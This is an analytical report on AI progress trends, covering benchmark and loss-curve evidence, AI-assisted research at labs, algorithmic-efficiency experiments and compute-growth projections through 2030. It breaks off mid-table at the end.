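On benchmarks, the acceleration came more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of math tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models.

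Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit the ECI, the time horizon and the math index. Performance jumped when reasoning models appeared, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The data also can't be used to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer reasoning, because developers introduced both within a few months.

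WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and math, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three would rise if developers became better at training for checkable tests.

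METR's time horizon shows the largest change. It used to double every seven months, which multiplied it by 3.3 each year. For models released from 2024 on, it has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The speed of improvement is therefore more certain than any claim that a model can do, say, a 20-hour task. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

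In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they don't show whether models' judgment is improving slowly or just started from a lower level.

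Google DeepMind, which has published less, gives a contrasting account. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate with no significant acceleration. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and a larger organizational effort. This is limited but direct evidence that extra compute still improves models, though it comes from a company with an interest in justifying its spending on chips.

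### What happened in early 2026

The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss has at least five possible explanations, and several could be true together.

#### Deferred work

OpenAI may have saved up improvements and released them all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Many people also believe OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research, and then did a few progressively larger training runs on chips it already had. The dates fit, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

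Only this explanation accounts for both the long flat stretch and the fall. It also explains why the break is weaker for Anthropic, whose loss never went flat. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. The record after February 2026 covers only about nine months, which is too short to tell.

#### Larger runs and better methods

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it cannot separate the effect of more compute per run from that of better algorithms or training data, which would also lower the loss.

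According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, so these models used less than five times as much. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would mean a 125-fold increase over three years. If McCandlish is right, better methods must account for most of Anthropic's progress per training run. This is weak evidence about OpenAI, which may have relied more on size.

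#### AI help with research

AI systems that do part of the research might speed up progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to internal evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI help probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

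Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a doubling would require. Capability depends on training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no more compute than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra suggests the figure is now nearer ten, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

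Outsiders can't check the main finding because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, also offers a simpler reading of the public data by breaking the ECI down by company. Only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI research assistants had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it used to, instead of about twice as fast.

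In October, Google DeepMind's record also counted against a large effect from AI assistance. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was more optimistic. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

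METR's finding, even if it is right, concerns capability scores at Anthropic, while the sharpest break in loss is at OpenAI. AI help may well have contributed there, but nothing published so far shows how much.

#### A measurement artifact

Toby Ord, who made the case against scaling in *The Scaling Paradox*, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. One of his concerns is that OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. The recent models could have improved much more at code than at predicting text in general.

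Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their base models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and swapping one for another hardly changed his main results. This is decent evidence that code is a fair test, although none of the models came from OpenAI, and a company's private codebase is a narrower sample than code in general.

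Mowshowitz mentions two other worries. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and it changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart may understate progress between those two models. That would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't create a steep fall two years later.

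An artifact could exaggerate the break but probably didn't cause it. Anthropic used different code and also found a faster decline in 2026, and the models with the lowest losses solve problems that their predecessors could not. Deferred work followed by larger runs seems to be the best single explanation for OpenAI's curve. It is unknown how much AI assistance contributed.

### Why capability scores did not jump as well

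Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, although one might expect benchmark scores to have sped up then if OpenAI's base models began to improve seven times as fast.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible reason in a research note of December 5, 2026, described by Techkoll. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from producing many tokens before they answer. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, because the tests behind the two indexes let models write as much as they like, but only next-token prediction affects loss. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

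This fits the record fairly well. From late 2024 through 2025, OpenAI's models learned to use long reasoning, and scores rose quickly while loss stayed flat. In 2026, loss fell quickly and scores kept rising at about the same pace. Gains from lower loss may have taken over just as gains from reasoning slowed. METR presents this idea as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The note doesn't establish that gains from reasoning slowed in 2026.

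Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of open-weight models to their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points per year of release date, while the open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year. This suggests that about half of the progress came without any improvement in prediction. He isn't sure that this applies to closed frontier models, whose developers may divide their effort differently.

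The scale of the indexes could also matter. A point on the ECI comes from a statistical model of which tests are harder than others and doesn't correspond to a natural unit of ability. Rapid progress on problems that few benchmarks contain, such as open questions in mathematics, might barely raise the index.

### The AI100 panel and the missing compute

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field about every five years. In November 2026, its panel judged that scaling is reaching its limits.

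The records don't support this if it means that the largest models have stopped improving or are about to. The loss of both companies' models fell faster in 2026 than before, the ECI kept its pace, and both companies have better models that they haven't released. The panel can't have used Anthropic's loss data, which came out in December, and it had little or no time to consider OpenAI's.

The judgment could still be right in another sense, if each improvement now takes so much more compute that developers can't afford many more of them. Testing this requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which OpenAI's chart doesn't show. Raschka welcomed the data but said he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

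The published curve would look the same whether OpenAI used three times as much compute or 300 times, so it can't show whether returns on compute are diminishing faster than expected. If OpenAI's loss follows the Chinchilla formula, and the lowest possible loss on its code is between 0.4 and 0.6, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take roughly 6 to 60 times the compute with unchanged methods. If OpenAI used only three times as much, better methods account for much of the fall, and diminishing returns on compute are a minor issue for now. If it used 300 times as much, returns were worse than the formula predicts, and the fall, though impressive, would be a sign of trouble.

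The compute for a single training run is also an incomplete measure, because final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. Anthropic could therefore keep each run below 10²⁶ FLOP while spending far more on the experiments that made such efficient runs possible. Training compute also leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers, which the customer pays for and which accounts for part of the model's capability score.

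## What training experiments say about the sources of progress

Unlike OpenAI's loss chart, an experiment can separate the effect of extra compute from the effect of better methods. Researchers train two models with the same amount of compute but change one thing, such as the training text or the network design. They then work out how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a score that the new one reaches with 10¹⁸, the new method is ten times as compute-efficient.

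Few people outside the large companies can afford to run training experiments on large models. The public experiments therefore use small ones, and much of the argument is about whether their results also hold for frontier models.

### Better data and better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han collected a public model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. A recipe means everything except the text, including the network's design, the learning rate and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program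 that predicts which pages will improve a model.

The researchers used compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and searched for the best balance of model size and data at each budget. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss would have been a poor measure for models trained on different text.

At the largest budget, the 2025 data made training 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, and the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made training about 15 times as efficient, an improvement of 1.57 times a year, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

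The result also depends on which tests are used. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes code, patents and parliamentary debates, appeared worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests are in ordinary web English. Programming tests might have ranked the collections differently.

Patel and Han give several reasons why data may matter less at the frontier. Their largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Frontier models also need so much text that a strict filter would force developers to repeat the same pages many times. Much work on model design is meant to keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work shows little benefit in a small experiment, even if a large run would be impossible without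 it.

The experiment still supports Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data had improved recent models far more than the better-known changes to their design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar view from nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 instead of about $43,000. The paper splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 8 from data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from better use of the chips, but the split is an educated guess that nobody has tested by experiment.

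### The older estimate of algorithmic progress

Most forecasts of AI progress have relied on a historical estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered over 200 published results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that a model's parameters and data count for more the later it appears:

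L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. If two models have the same size and amount of training text but the later one has a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to better methods.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. This rate implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold, so it contributed more. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

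The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since called the objections to such assumptions potentially devastating. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is now a tenfold gain a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. That range is too wide to be of much use for forecasting, but even a twofold gain each year is substantial.

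### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through training experiments. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made the Transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer.

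They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

This is what one would expect if the two networks follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the LSTM's excess loss falls in proportion to C^−a and the Transformer's in proportion to C^−b, where b is larger. The Transformer's efficiency gain G at compute C is then

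G = K × C^(b/a − 1)

where K is a constant. If b were 25% larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 1.8, even if nobody improved the Transformer at all.

Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 352 times. The move from the 2020 scaling recipe to Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues account for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000, and they suggest that the rest may come from data, tokenizers and changes they did not study. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might give a gain of only about 20 times.

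A measured rate of progress can therefore mislead, because it depends on the baseline. If developers trained ever-larger Transformers of a single improved design, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of a standard Transformer.

The training experiments matter to the compute-wall argument because they imply that compute and methods are not separate sources of progress. If training runs stopped growing, developers would keep the efficiency they already had, but the Transformer's lead over older designs would stop widening. New ideas might also become harder to find, because some of the best ones look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed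 a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Ho notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so applying the results to frontier budgets requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Anthropic's 2026 models fit this pattern if, as Sam McCandlish says, most took less than five times GPT-4's compute. Developers who hit a wall could also still test new ideas on today's enormous clusters. A wall would probably slow efficiency gains, perhaps by a lot, but these experiments give little reason to think it would end them.

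### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a more detailed record of how efficiency improves. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Everyone uses the same hardware and the same source of text, so nearly all the improvement comes from the training recipe and better use of the chips.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April, METR classified every record by the source of its idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it 1.6 times faster. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the optimizer Muon, compared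 with a third of the later records. Developers later used Muon to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so at least one idea from the speedrun has worked at a much larger scale.

The early progress was mostly catch-up. In July, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $200 of human labor before the 19th record and about $2,500 after it, because contributors had used up most of the ready-made ideas. But the cost then stayed at about $2,500 while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Contributors told METR that they were getting better at finding good ideas, even as those ideas got scarcer.

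This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns to research, but it covers only a doubling of speed. METR estimated the hours partly by interviewing two contributors and partly by having an AI model read the code, and it doubts that the hours needed would stay flat over a wider range. One contributor said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. That is much less likely to be true of a frontier developer, for whom a single realistic test may cost millions of dollars.

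### What AI agents contributed

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents working with people. METR judged the ideas behind them shallow to moderate in depth, much like many recent human ones. But one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

These records omit the number and cost of failed attempts. For a fairer comparison, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. Agents tend to make quick gains and then level off, whereas human progress on the speedrun is roughly proportional to spending. An agent therefore makes more progress than a human only on budgets below the horizon.

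METR started agents based on six models at the contest's 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on model usage and chips for its experiments. Staff then reran the agents' solutions many times to separate real gains from lucky timings. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were worth adopting, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs."

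These horizons are small next to the roughly $250,000 of labor that people had put into the speedrun. They also depend heavily on how much human labor a 1% improvement is assumed to cost. At $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and at $1,000 it falls to $120. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

The results are also compatible with METR's later finding that AI had probably helped to double Anthropic's pace. The speedrun test covered agents working alone on a heavily optimized problem, while Anthropic's researchers work alongside AI and were using newer models. The July figures are best treated as a baseline for agents that developers have since replaced.

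### Returns to reinforcement learning

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, which was responsible for much of the improvement in 2025. Researchers measure its returns by stopping at intervals during training and recording the pass rate, the share of unseen tasks that the model gets right. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

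R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. When the compute C reaches C_mid, the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and A. The pass rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the ceiling.

A ceiling below 100% would be a performance wall for that method and set of tasks, but it is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both this curve and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points without limit. Both matched the data almost perfectly, because most training runs end long before the curve flattens. The predictions were reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and were less reliable for coding and planning than for math.

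Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates the returns at the frontier from charts that OpenAI published with o1. It compares how more reinforcement learning and more inference compute affect scores on AIME, a math competition. Letting the model reason with 100 times the compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so a 60-point gain would take twice as many factors of ten, or about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

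Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about Ord's figure of 10,000. Ord estimated it from an early chart with only a few points from which to judge the slopes, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one. Ord's figure is a reasonable reading of the chart, but it provides little evidence about how developers train models now.

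### Returns to longer reasoning

Researchers measure the returns to inference compute by giving the same model different token budgets and plotting its score against the number of tokens. The score typically rises by a similar amount with each doubling of tokens, then levels off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found this pattern in models from every period examined, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores leveled off. Extra reasoning can partly replace training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that the best models trained with ten times as much compute reached with about 111,000 tokens.

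In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from longer reasoning. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assumes that the newer model was built on the older one. The reasoning model's trend line shows what it would score if it used only as many tokens as the older model. Any improvement at that token count comes from training, and the rest comes from longer reasoning.

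| Test | Boost at equal tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The division is a little artificial, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. But the distinction still matters, because longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

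In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord applied the same concern to METR's time horizons. Ord divided the cost of reaching a model's time horizon by the horizon's length to get an hourly cost, which can be compared with a human engineer's $120. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Hourly costs also seemed higher for models with longer horizons, so Ord concluded that unsustainable spending on inference was partly driving METR's trend. Ord noted that the data covered few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

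In reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a model will naturally use more tokens on an eight-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would charge more for it. The cost becomes a problem only if it rises as a share of what a human would charge. Gains could be repeated while that share stays constant, but a gain that comes from moving closer to the human price can happen only once.

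Redwood's argument used invented data, but a follow-up, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* (2026), tested it on METR's results. Recent models completed tasks near the limit of their time horizons for about 3% of the human cost, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Counting only tasks that a model completed for less than 1/32 of the human cost barely changed the rate of progress, with horizons still doubling about every three months.

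The follow-up also explains why Ord's costs were so much higher. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon, so Ord's method divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of, say, 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

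The follow-up has the better evidence on METR's tasks because it covers more models and measures the cost of each task directly. However, it has to estimate prices from token counts, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed attempts raised the costs of some reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend.

Ord's earlier result can also be right. Competition math problems don't get longer from year to year, so using 30 times as many tokens on one makes the answer more expensive. Reasoning models seem to have brought a large one-time increase in spending per question, followed by progress on longer tasks at a fairly steady fraction of the cost of paying a human to do them.

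### One-time and repeatable gains

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew from a very low base. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining, a 100-fold increase makes the two equal and only doubles the total training cost. Another 100-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Developers could therefore get the early gains at little extra cost, but later ones will have to come from larger budgets or from better methods and training tasks.

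Some efficiency gains have limits. No program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so better use of existing hardware can't keep yielding tenfold improvements. Filtering web text also has a limit, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Newly written, purchased or AI-generated data might extend these gains, but they didn't test any of these.

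Recipe improvements look more repeatable, since contributors to the speedrun kept finding them after the easy ones were gone, without needing more resources for each one. The growth in task length also looks more repeatable, at least in that users could afford more of it. An agent costs 3% as much as a person, and that share could double five times before the two cost the same. But the constant share covers only the cost of using a model, and doesn't show that developers can keep paying for the training that makes each new model better.

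The fastest gains depend on other developers' progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. Part of this drop probably comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a stronger one. In one early example, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of the original's training compute. If frontier models stopped improving, small models could keep catching up for a while, but distillation would help less as the gap closed.

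## Projections of how much compute can still grow

If later gains need more compute, the pace of progress depends partly on how fast developers can add it. Forecasters usually extend the past growth of training compute to some future year and list what a training run of that size would need. They then estimate how much of each input the world could supply by then and look for the one that would run short first.

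### The limits through 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected how large training runs could get by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. For each input to training, Epoch AI estimated the 2030 supply, the share one developer could get, and the largest run that share would allow.

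| Input | Largest training run possible by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Power looked likely to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centers were using about 20 gigawatts at the time of the projection. Developers could afford to build the power plants, since power would cost only about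 40% as much as the chips. The grid is harder to expand, because new transmission lines take about ten years to build and new plants were waiting about five years for a connection.

Chips were the next constraint. The 2030 run would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI's median projection was that there would be enough chips for a run over four times larger than the trend required. The main constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of that memory.

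The data estimate is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, over 30 times as much as the largest known training set in 2024. If developers increased model size and data 30-fold each, they could use 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a single run. Text alone would therefore not be enough to continue the trend. Images and video might roughly double the supply, if models learn as much from them as from text. Models could also generate training data, which might double the compute used for a run and works best where a computer can check the results.

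The last limit is that a training run processes text in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next one starts. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, making them larger helps little. If a developer linked data centers across the United States with an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber, signals would need about 0.11 seconds to synchronize the sites after each batch. A 300-day run could then process at most 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the largest possible run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 300 times the trend.

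Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. Its low estimate for a network of sites is a tenth of the compute this trend requires, but at that growth rate the shortfall amounts to a delay of only about 20 months. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the necessary cluster of chips would cost.

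### Growth since the projection

Computing power from AI chips has so far grown within the range Epoch AI projected in 2024. Its model assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's, which implies that total computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026). The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster, doubling every seven months.

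Training compute can't grow faster than chip production forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year, like the training compute of frontier models, while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two years. They could then make training runs longer or move chips from experiments to training, but eventually training compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. It would keep growing, but more slowly, which is a mild kind of supply wall.

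Developers don't seem to be scaling up compute as much as they could. On the 2024 trend, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than an eighth of that.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again found that growth could continue on trend to 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

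Money may be the firmest limit on compute growth. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and that rate is growing fourfold annually. After four more years of such growth, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in late 2030, a sixth of the $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn annually. The growth rate therefore has to fall before then, even if chips and power are plentiful.

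### Longer lead times

Growth could also slow before any input runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
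| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Long lead times would matter less if investors were willing to pay for several steps at once. Epoch AI expected them to pay for one step, then wait to see what the resulting model earned before deciding on the next. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote the essay, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

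This argument applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total. It also acknowledged that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and that some companies build much faster than others. For example, xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one to two years.

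The slowdown that Epoch AI forecast hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing about threefold a year, faster than at the time of the forecast. Anthropic has committed more than $540 billion in advance, so at least some companies aren't waiting to see the returns on each step before committing to the next. But money can't remove every delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

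### What a slowdown would cost

Slower growth in compute would not slow progress by the same proportion, because efficiency is also improving. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute growth falls to twofold, effective compute still grows sixfold.

Capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, progress would therefore slow by about 28%, because the logarithm of 6 is 72% of the logarithm of 12. A tenfold increase would take about 15 months instead of 11. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so progress would fall from about 16 points a year to about 12.

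This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to test new ideas, or if some ideas help only in larger models, slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. The table shows how large this effect would be if half of the growth in efficiency (measured in logarithms) depends on compute growth (middle column) and if all of it does (last column).

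| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency independent of compute | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
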